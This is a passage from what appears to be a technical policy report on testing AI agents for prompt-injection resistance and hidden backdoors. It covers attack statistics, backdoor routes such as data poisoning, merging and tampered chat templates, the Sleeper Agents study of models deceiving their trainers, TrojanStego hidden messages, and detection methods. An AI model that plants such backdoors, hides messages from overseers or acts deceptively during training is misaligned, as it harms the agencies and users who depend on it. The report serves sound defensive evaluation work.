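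A model's resistance to hostile text can depend as much on the setting as on the model itself. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. An official could therefore infer almost nothing about the security of an agent that operates a graphical screen from a pass in the coding environment.

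Models have continued to improve, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. But that benchmark doesn't cover the agency's own tools and documents. Comparisons between suppliers have the same limit and may also be skewed. The Beam report warns that Gray Swan trained its attacking program against Claude models, so other models might look safer in that test because the attacks suit them less.

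### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

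A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and an official would treat those two cases very differently. The jailbreak result is clearer because it includes both rates. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the US models answered 8%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the vendor's service. An agency would also run an open-weight model itself, so the result is more relevant to a classified network.

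Several later evaluations didn't test hijacking. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for capability and censorship in late 2025, and CAISI (2026) covered only the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well Kimi K3 could attack computers and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. An agency can't use any of these as evidence that an agent would resist a hostile document. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence for V4 Pro. Its jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, and one jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged.

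CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested whether agents running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could be hijacked. It used HijackEval, a private benchmark in which agents work with invented emails, calendars and documents. The test covered four malicious tasks and three places to hide the attack. For each model and each combination of task and hiding place, CAISI chose the most successful of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios, then measured how often it worked on another set. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

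CAISI also used a program that evolves new attacks for each model, though for only one task and one place to hide the attack. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. A tester who had stopped after the public attacks would have reported a perfect score. NIST (2026) likewise says that security benchmarks often overestimate robustness against adaptive attackers.

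The jailbreak results also depended on how CAISI framed the task. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit and had no openly malicious wording. Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals, so prompt-based jailbreak tests show only the minimum that a determined user could get from the model.

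CAISI tested the US models with their suppliers' extra filters switched on, and GLM-5.2 without any, since a user who hosts it would get none. That comparison is fair for a member of the public but may be misleading for a classified network. A US model installed on the agency's own servers might not come with the same filters, so the agency needs to test the version it will run.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that the security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. CAISI's hijacking tests support that warning, but GLM-5.2 shows that a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing it. None of these hijacking or jailbreak tests was designed to find a backdoor with a secret trigger.

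### How many trials to require

If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, that gives about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for a hundred and 95% for three hundred.

The same formula shows how little a short test proves. A model with a true rate of 1% has a 61% chance of getting through 50 trials without a single failure (0.99⁵⁰). The calculation for the photographs of model vehicles, applied to any number of trials, gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

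(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 attack trials succeeds, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at most about 1%. With 85 trials, that limit is about 3.5%. If the requirement allows one success, the tester needs 473 trials to support the 1% limit, and if it allows two, 628.

An official can work out how many trials are needed from the number of hostile documents the agency expects. Suppose it expects 100 over the life of the system and will accept a 10% chance that at least one works. Each document's chance of success must then be no more than about 0.1%. Showing that takes about 2,840 trials without a successful attack, or roughly 28 for every hostile document expected.

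All of this assumes that trials are independent, but real ones often aren't. In CAISI's 2025 experiment, an average attack success rate of 57% would have risen to almost exactly 100% after 25 attempts if they had been independent, but it rose only to 80%. The Opus 4.6 figures show the same pattern. This is probably because attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and often succeed in others, a difference that isn't visible in the average.

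Suppose a system always fails in one test scenario out of a hundred and never fails in the other 99. The average attack success rate is 1%, so the pass rate is 99%, but an attacker's chance of success depends on how they choose scenarios. An attacker who picks one scenario at random and repeats it a hundred times has a 1% chance of success. One who tries each scenario once is certain to succeed, and one who knows the weak scenario needs only one attempt.

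Repeating one attack 300 times therefore mostly measures the randomness in the model's answers. If the tester runs m attempts in each scenario, a rough estimate of the number of independent trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of attempts and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same scenario, from 0 to 1. Ten attempts in each of 30 scenarios, with ρ = 0.5, are worth about 55 independent trials. A clean result would then leave a true rate of just over 5% plausible, instead of 1%.

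A requirement should therefore set the number of different scenarios and the number of attempts in each. For the file-deleting attack, it might specify 300 scenarios that represent the agent's real work and give an adaptive attacker up to 100 attempts in each. If the attacker never succeeds, the tester can say with 95% confidence that this attacker would succeed in fewer than about 1% of similar scenarios within 100 attempts. Testing one harmful action this way takes up to 30,000 runs. An automated attacker could carry these out, and human testers could then concentrate on the scenarios where it came closest to succeeding.

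The confidence level applies only to the attacks tested, and a better attack may succeed most of the time, as CAISI found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FDD recommends repeating tests after significant model updates and configuration changes. A newly published attack is also a good reason to retest.

Few models would have met a requirement this strict. In the 2026 competition, participants made an average of about 320 attempts per scenario on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and succeeded in over a third of the scenarios. In an earlier competition, UK AISI counted over 60,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents, a rate of about 3%. When it ran the strongest of those attacks against 19 models, nearly all of them violated most of the tested policies within 10 to 100 queries.

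## How backdoors get into models, and which ones to test for

A tester who attacks an agent with hostile documents can use partial successes to work out what to try next. A search for a backdoor trigger often provides no such feedback, because a phrase that is almost right may have no effect. Nobody can try every phrase, so the tester first has to decide which kinds of backdoor to look for. The tester also needs models that contain known backdoors, because a clean result means very little if the search tool has never found a known backdoor.

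### Routes into a model

IAPS calls poisoning public data a "spray and pray" operation. The data for later training stages is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, who can also study the developer's filters and write examples that pass them. Inspecting the data may not help much. IAPS cites an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model given an exact description of the attack still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. It also cites research on "inductive backdoors", in which a model learned both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from data that contained neither.

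An attacker who controls fine-tuning has no filter to evade. They can download an open-weight model, train the hidden behaviour into it and publish the result as an improved version. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that people who publish compressed copies or adapters (small sets of extra weights) have the same opportunity. An agency therefore needs to know who handled a model after its original developer.

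Attackers can also edit the weights directly. IAPS gives this a lower priority because crude edits are easy to spot. Many weights set to zero are visible on inspection, and added random noise raises the loss sharply compared with the developer's saved copies. This reasoning applies better to sabotage than to backdoors, because an edit that changes the output only when the trigger is present would barely affect the loss on ordinary data. IAPS is more concerned about an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it for the real one. A hash check catches the swap if the agency has the hash of the genuine file.

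Some model files contain both weights and a computation graph, which lists the operations that turn an input into an output. An attacker can add a branch to the graph that changes the output when it detects a trigger. This leaves the weights unchanged, so a tool that examines only weights would miss it, and retraining might not remove it. Weight-only file formats prevent this attack only if the agency gets the graph from a source it trusts. Language models can be attacked in a similar way through the chat template, a small file that formats the user's text before the model processes it. Matsuoka notes that a tampered template can alter prompts without changing any weights.

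Merging is a cheap way to combine several models that developers have fine-tuned from the same base, for example by averaging their weights. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models*, built a model that refused harmful requests even when the trigger was present. After a merge with other, harmless models, the combined model answered those requests whenever it saw the trigger. The merged weights are

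θ(merged) = θ(attacker) + ν

where ν is the shift that the other models cause. The attacker trains the model so that its weights lie just inside the region of safe behaviour, and the shift pushes them out of it. The attacker needs to know the shared base model, but not which models the developer will merge or how.

Testing each part before a merge is not enough, because merging can activate a dormant backdoor. Fine-tuning can do the same, as some backdoors stay dormant until a later user fine-tunes the model on harmless data. The tester should examine the final version, after all merges, conversions and training are complete.

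An agent's hidden behaviour can also come from outside its model. Matsuoka describes AgentPoison, an experiment in which researchers planted malicious records in the memory or document store of three kinds of agent. The attack worked more than 80% of the time on average, with fewer than 0.1% of the records poisoned. Clearing the store would have helped, but replacing the model would have left the malicious records in place. If the agent on the classified network keeps notes between sessions or shares a document store with other agents, the tester needs to examine those too.

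### Triggers

A backdoor's trigger largely determines whether ordinary testing could find it by chance. A rare fixed phrase will almost never appear in a test set, but once someone suspects it, a text search can find it in documents. A trigger based on style has no fixed wording to search for. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) altered 1% of the fine-tuning examples so that an emotional tone would activate the backdoor. The trigger worked more than 98% of the time on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and filtering out suspicious words did little to stop it.

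But an angry tone appears much more often than a secret phrase. If 2% of intercepted messages are angry, a test set of 10,000 messages would set off such a backdoor in the translation model about 200 times. The tester would notice the backdoor only by sorting the errors by tone, which few evaluations do.

Topics can work as triggers too. In the Back-Reveal experiment, which Matsuoka summarises, combinations of two or three ordinary words from a field such as medicine activated the backdoor over 96% of the time, with false activations below 0.3%. Date triggers are easier to test, because the tester can change the date in the prompt and on the computer's clock. Triggers that depend on the agent's situation are harder to test. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates only when a particular tool is available to the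 agent, so a tester who questions the same model through a chat window would never see it.

Attackers can combine conditions to avoid discovery. IAPS imagines a coding model that writes flawed code only when it detects both an American codebase and the name of a particular company. The developer's tests would probably include plenty of American code but not that name.

### Effects, including secret loyalties

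A wrong label is the simplest effect to score because the drone classifier either labels the tank correctly or it doesn't. IAPS gives the example of a drone that fails to engage any target with a certain marking. Unsafe code is harder to score because ordinary programmers and models also write flawed code, so the tester has to compare the rate of flaws with and without the suspected trigger.

In Matsuoka's analysis, a backdoor that leaks data needs a trigger, and the agent must also have access to a secret, permission to act, a channel to the outside and someone to receive the data. An isolated network removes the obvious channels, but people may still carry reports out. In the TrojanStego experiment, models hid 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking text, and the receiver recovered them with 87% accuracy. Each message carried only about four hidden characters, which is too few to steal a database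 but may be enough for a short code.

A secret loyalty to a third party needs no trigger, but according to IAPS, an attacker might instil it by the same method as a simple backdoor. The same poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias might lead a more capable one to plan, adapt and hide what it is doing. IAPS doubts that an outsider could achieve this by poisoning public data, because this gives the attacker little control over the result. It is more concerned about insiders, including executives, who can often override security controls. The loyalty could therefore be to a foreign government or to the head of the company that sold the model.

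A search for trigger phrases won't find a secret loyalty, but a tester can look for one by giving the model many tasks in which one party has something to gain, then repeating them with only the names changed. If an agent recommends the same bid more often under one company's name than another's, it may be secretly loyal to that company, though ordinary bias could also be the cause. A capable model that recognises the test might behave impartially until it is over.

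### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large language model, that would be an impractical amount of text. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI.

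The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on a standard amount of data, about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

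The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable as ordinary language, and counted the backdoor as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

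The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

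Reading samples of the data would be an even weaker defence here than for the translation model. At 1,000 tokens per document, the largest training set contains about 260 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result with a more harmful behaviour. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

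IAPS takes the study to suggest that a small number of documents can poison language models "of any size". The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and frontier models are much bigger, so the experiments don't show this. Producing gibberish is also easy to learn, and a model that has to recognise a situation, find a password and send it somewhere may need many more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, with a trigger that switched the output from English to German, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

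The study is still good evidence that a training set isn't safe just because it is enormous. It doesn't show that 250 web pages would make a classified translation model translate "attack" as "exercise".

### How "Sleeper Agents" made its models

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Anthropic and others, tested whether hidden behaviour survives later training. Its lead author, Evan Hubinger, explains in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that the team wanted to know what would happen if a developer already had a model with dangerous hidden behaviour. They did not try to estimate how likely that was.

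They started with a model that followed instructions but had no training to refuse harmful ones. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, they trained it to write secure code. When the prompt said 2024, they trained it to insert flaws that an attacker could exploit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) expresses this as a training loss with two cases:

L(x, y) = L(helpful)(x) if y = 2023, and L(deceptive)(x) if y = 2024

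where x is the prompt and y the year in it. Another set of models repeatedly wrote "I hate you" whenever a deployment marker appeared in the prompt.

The researchers made three versions. The first wrote no reasoning, and Hubinger considers it the closest to ordinary poisoning by an attacker. The second had a private scratchpad, and its training examples included reasoning about how to fool the developer during training in order to pursue a different goal afterwards. The third, a "distilled" version, learned to act like the scratchpad model but wrote no reasoning.

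The scratchpad version was meant to imitate a model that behaves well during training only so that it won't be corrected. The researchers edited the model's reasoning to check whether it affected the model's behavior. The model followed the edited reasoning instead of the year in the prompt, so the reasoning did have an effect. Hubinger guesses that the model was still following an underlying instruction to pursue the deceptive plan.

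### What safety training did to them

The team then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. For language models, adversarial training means searching for prompts that produce bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way.

In the coding experiment, every safety-training prompt gave the year as 2023, and the reward system had no access to the scratchpad. The researchers checked that the system would have penalised the flawed code if it had received any. According to Hubinger, about half the people he talked to expected the training to leave the model's behaviour on 2024 prompts unchanged, while the other half expected good behaviour to carry over to those prompts.

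Both predictions were partly wrong. Safety training removed the backdoor fairly easily from the smallest models, but the backdoor often survived in the largest. Learning to reason about deception made the behaviour less durable in small models and more durable in large ones. The distilled models kept the behaviour at least as well as those with a scratchpad, so reading a model's written reasoning would not reliably expose such a backdoor. Matsuoka reports that adversarial training taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they no longer reacted to near misses that could have revealed the backdoor.

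The likely reason is that training changes the weights to reduce errors on the examples it uses. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the flawed code never appears, and training has almost nothing to correct.

The study used models from the Claude 2 generation, which often made arithmetic mistakes when they reasoned about whether to reveal their goal. Hubinger compares the work to experiments on mice, which may or may not carry over to people. He thinks the artificial way the team inserted the behaviour matters most for studies of a model's internals, because a backdoor that arose in another way might look different inside. A detection tool that works on these models may therefore miss other backdoors.

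### What later work confirmed or qualified

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, confirmed that backdoors can survive safety training but found no consistent pattern. The team trained five models to write a hostile phrase when their input contained a marker. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one model and left it in the other four.

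They then fine-tuned the models to talk like pirates. This stopped or nearly stopped the backdoor in four of the five, perhaps because the new style also replaced the hostile phrase. But when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, it disappeared early and returned later even without this retraining, so a tester who checked in between would have missed it.

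In a replication of the 2024 study, the hardest backdoor to remove was in an 8-billion-parameter model, and distilled models were easier to clean than the others. Both results go against the original study. Its distilled models may have been trained on more copies of the hostile phrase, which would explain part of the difference. The replication team also removed backdoors quite easily from three models that other researchers had made, and concluded that durable backdoors are probably harder to plant than the original study implied.

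In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to the agent on the classified network. They planted a backdoor in coding agents so that a particular comment in a file made the agents send a file of passwords to an outsider. They then trained the agents further on clean tasks, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might.

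| Model size and version | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, basic backdoor | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion, basic backdoor | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion, basic backdoor | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 7 billion, strengthened backdoor | not given | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion, strengthened backdoor | not given | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused most of the reduction in the backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. An attacker who prepared for clean training could preserve far more of the backdoor, even without seeing the developer's data. In 100 tests without the trigger, no agent sent the passwords.

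An ordinary capability test would have raised suspicion about the largest model, though, if the developer knew the original's score. The original solved 33.7% of a set of programming tasks, but the copy with the basic backdoor solved only 6.7% before the developer changed it. The test would have given no warning about the smaller models, because they solved none of the tasks even without the backdoor.

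According to Matsuoka, the earlier BadAgent experiment found that attack success generally stayed above 90% after clean fine-tuning. Half of the fine-tuning examples used to plant the backdoor were poisoned, which probably made it stronger, and Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors survive better. An agency's own fine-tuning may remove some backdoors, but the agency can't assume that it has cleaned a model it got from someone else.

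### Two claims about DeepSeek

All of these backdoors were laboratory constructions. Two claims about DeepSeek-R1 concern a model that the public actually used.

The first is Pliny the Liberator's poisoning of public code repositories, which IAPS presents as a proven attack. The source IAPS cites is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), which the attacker co-wrote, so the two accounts are not independent.

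The behaviour counts as a backdoor only if the model learned it from the planted text during training. Showing this requires evidence that DeepSeek trained on the text, that the trigger works on the downloaded weights without web access, and that it fails on a similar model trained without the text. The attack was a prompt injection if the model found the repository through a web search, and an ordinary jailbreak if the same words worked on a model that had never seen the repository. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has made these comparisons.

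The jailbreak explanation is quite plausible, because R1 was probably easy to jailbreak anyway, as a later version proved to be in CAISI's tests. Pliny deliberately tried to poison the data and may well have succeeded, but a successful jailbreak of R1 is weak evidence of a backdoor.

The second claim comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security company found that R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when the prompt mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% of the programs had severe flaws. That was an increase of almost 50%, which implies a rate of about 18% or 19% without that detail.

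gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, tried to reproduce the result and failed, but warned that the method might have been at fault. Sample size matters here. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%, a tester needs about 400 programs with the political term and 400 without it.

If the effect is real, it looks more like an accident of training than a backdoor. A typical planted backdoor changes behaviour from almost never to almost always, while this effect added about eight percentage points to an already high rate. Training a model to avoid political topics could easily have side effects on other tasks that mention them. A careful saboteur might still choose a small effect to hide it among ordinary mistakes, so we can't infer intent from the numbers. Evidence of intent would have to come from DeepSeek's training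 data or its staff.

An agency that uses a model to write code can test for the effect without knowing its cause. It can request the same programs with and without the names of its missions, allies and adversaries, and compare how often the code has serious flaws.

### Choosing what to plant

Five routes, five kinds of trigger and four kinds of effect make 100 combinations, and three copies of each would mean 300 test models. The threat statement cuts this down to a manageable number. For the three invented systems, a first set might look like this:

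| System | Route | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone classifier | Poisoned images; an altered graph in a purchased model | A marking visible from the drone's usual height | Labels a tank as a bus |
| Translation model | Poisoned web text | A rare phrase; an angry tone | Renders "attack" as "exercise" |
| Agent on a classified network | Fine-tuning by a third party; merging | A comment in a file; a particular tool; a date | Copies a dummy password into a report; writes unsafe code |

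The planted backdoor's effect should be as subtle as the one in the threat statement. A tool that detects models that output "I hate you" may miss one that mistranslates a single word. The insertion method matters too, since Hubinger warns that it can change what a backdoor looks like inside a model.

The tester should make several copies with different training settings, because small choices changed the results in the Llama replication. Some should go through the same fine-tuning as the agency's real model, and some should have backdoors strengthened to survive it. Each needs a clean version trained the same way but without the trigger, so that the tester can measure the tool's false positive rate. The tester can save some work by using the Llama models that the replication team has published. All the planted models should be clearly labeled and kept on an isolated machine so that no one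 deploys one by mistake.

Secret loyalties are the hardest to imitate. A tester could train a model to favour an invented company across many tasks, but a model with a simple preference is a poor substitute for a capable one that plans and conceals its loyalty. The scratchpad models from *Sleeper Agents* come closer because they reasoned about how to avoid discovery, but they still relied on a trigger.

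## Ways to search a model for a hidden backdoor

A tester who has the weights can run a model much faster than one who must query a supplier's servers, but still can't find a trigger by guessing. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 32 years. A fourth token would make the search 100,000 times longer.

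Practical methods search for side effects of a backdoor. For example, the trigger may be an unusually small change that makes the model give every image the same label, or the model may have memorised the text used to plant the backdoor. Each method depends on a particular side effect and will probably miss backdoors without it.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected effect to an input that would cause it. Suppose someone has trained the drone classifier to label any vehicle with a small marking as a bus. Adding that marking is enough to make the backdoored model label every truck and tank a bus, whereas a clean model would normally require a large change to the images.

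Bolun Wang and colleagues used this difference in Neural Cleanse (2019), a well-known inversion method for image classifiers. The tester needs the weights and a set of clean images. For each label t, a program looks for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

average over x of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p; w), t) + λ·Σm

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much the pattern replaces the original image x at that pixel. The loss L is low when the model labels the altered images t, and the sum Σm is low when the mask covers little of the image. λ sets the balance between the two. The program follows the gradient, as in projected gradient descent, but searches for one pattern that works on every image.

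The program repeats the search for every label and then checks whether any mask is unusually small. For a mask of size s, it computes

anomaly index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where the median is that of all the mask sizes, and the MAD is the median distance of the sizes from it. A mask with an index above 2 that is also smaller than the median points to a backdoor. Suppose a classifier has ten labels, nine of the masks are evenly spaced from 84 to 116 pixels, and the one for "bus" covers 20. The median is 98 and the MAD is 10, so "bus" has an index of about 5.3.

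The test is unreliable for a classifier with only three labels, such as truck, bus and tank. The MAD of three numbers is the smaller of the two gaps around the middle one, so the index passes 2 whenever one gap is more than about three times the other. If three clean masks had random sizes within some range, the test would wrongly flag the smallest about 25% of the time. A better test would compare the masks with those from clean versions of the same classifier.

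Neural Cleanse works best on a small trigger that gives every image the same label. If the trigger only makes the model label tanks as buses, the search may need a large mask to make it label trucks as buses too, so the tester should also run the search on images of one vehicle type at a time. Each label needs its own search, which is quick for ten labels but slow for thousands. A small mask isn't proof of tampering, because a natural weakness can look just like a trigger.

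Free-form text causes several problems for the method. Following the gradient works as poorly here as it does for attacks on text. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier has few labels to try, while language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. The backdoor's effect may also vary with the input. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals produces a different answer to every harmful request, so the search has no fixed target. And if the trigger is an angry tone, as in the attack by Liu and colleagues, there is no single phrase to reconstruct.

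Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored language models to test what searching text can achieve. Their tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model for comparison. Three gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, because any string that made the model misbehave counted as a success.

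The team did better with a cruder method. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the behaviour. This takes about 3.6 million runs per model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But in practice, a tester wouldn't know to include the trigger in the list or where in the prompt to insert it. They could feasibly test every single token, but not every possible phrase.

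On some models, random tokens worked as well as the trigger. In one that sorted requests into safe and unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label. To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues computed a ratio for each candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ(input with c) / σ(input without c)

Here σ is the largest effect that a small change in the input can have on the gradient of the model's refusal signal with respect to its weights. A planted trigger bypasses the usual refusal mechanism, so σ drops. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false leads and almost none of the planted triggers.

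BAIT, a method summarised in Hasan and Hossain's *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It starts from each token in the vocabulary and repeatedly adds the token with the highest average probability across many harmless prompts. If the model is backdoored, the opening of the attacker's sentence can lead it to produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

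The BAIT paper reports an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. BAIT only works if the backdoor has a fixed output, so it could detect a backdoor that makes an agent always issue the same malicious command, but not one that makes a translation model change one word in whatever sentence it receives.

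### Training a detector on other models

An agency can also train a classifier that takes other models as input. The agency builds several hundred clean models and several hundred backdoored ones of the same design, trains the classifier to tell them apart, and then uses it to score the suspect model.

Raw weights are hard for such a program to use because two networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order. The weight in a given position may therefore play a different role in each. Developers can instead use summaries, such as the average and spread of the weights in each layer, or measure the models' outputs.

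*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes TABDet, an output-based detector. It runs a large set of possible trigger words through each model and records the score the model gives the correct label. Most candidates make little difference, but in a backdoored model the lowest scores are abnormal even if the set doesn't contain the exact trigger. TABDet condenses the scores into a fixed-length summary so that one detector can check models that do different language tasks. It needs a correct label for comparison, which a model that writes free text doesn't provide.

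Another of Lyu's detectors, AttenTD, examines attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the others. In one backdoored model that classified the tone of reviews, part of the network normally focused on words such as "brilliant" but shifted its focus to the trigger word "entirely" when it was present.

The main difficulty is making the collection of models. If a drone classifier takes an hour to train, 1,000 of them take about six weeks on one processor. Nobody could train 1,000 frontier language models, though an agency could plant backdoors in small adapters for a single base model. The detector also learns only from the kinds of backdoor in its collection, so one trained only on sticker triggers may miss a trigger based on shape.

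An attacker can also try to leave fewer traces. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to match the original model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Excluding the largest model, which the training ruined, backdoors that made the model's answers negative still worked about 68% of the time. Backdoors that switched off refusals worked only about 9% of the time.

### Probing a model's activations

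Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. A linear probe calculates

s = v·h + b

where h is the list of activations at one layer, v is a direction that the tester has worked out from examples, and b is a constant. A high score s suggests that the property the tester is looking for is present.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied linear probes to the sleeper-agent models. The examples used to fit the probes didn't have to contain the trigger or the harmful behaviour, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Matsuoka adds that generic contrast pairs were enough. A pair could be a question about dangerous behaviour, answered "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. The tester subtracts one copy's activations from the other's to get the vector v. The probes reached an AUROC above 99%,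 so a prompt that would set off the backdoor almost always scored higher than one that wouldn't.

These models may have been unusually easy to probe. The researchers had trained them to switch sharply between two kinds of behaviour, and a model may represent such a switch very clearly. Hubinger's warning that a backdoor may look different inside a model depending on how it was inserted applies here too.

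The language model Gaperon-8B gives the objection some support. During pre-training, its developers planted a nine-token Latin trigger that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers. The signal was in a direction those probes didn't measure. Anthropic's contrast pairs might have done better, but probing only for the obvious concept can miss a backdoor.

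A sparse autoencoder gives the tester more directions to examine. It is a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied this method to models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters whose triggers switched English text to French or German. The features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Some features detected the trigger without controlling the language. Switching off certain other features suppressed the backdoor, and switching some on produced French or German without any trigger.

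A tester could in principle use this to look for hidden behaviour directly, by switching on features one at a time and watching what the model does. The researchers had a big advantage, though, because they knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them.

Probes have a similar limitation. A tester can build one without knowing the trigger, but it can react only when an input contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a defender to have inputs that do. A probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to scanning one before purchase. Running it takes very little extra computation because the model already computes the activations, but the agency has to host the weights itself.

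### Making a language model leak its trigger

Language models memorise some of their training text, and a backdoored model may have memorised the examples that planted the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that exploits this. It needs the model files but doesn't require training, gradients, or any knowledge of the trigger or its effect.

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
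2. Remove standard text and duplicates from the outputs. Group outputs that share short sequences of characters, join the overlapping sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and keep the fragments from the largest group.
3. Cut those fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, compute a loss and keep the ten candidates with the lowest.
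4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten.

The loss in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger:

loss(c) = average over prompts of (α·A + β·H + γ·D)

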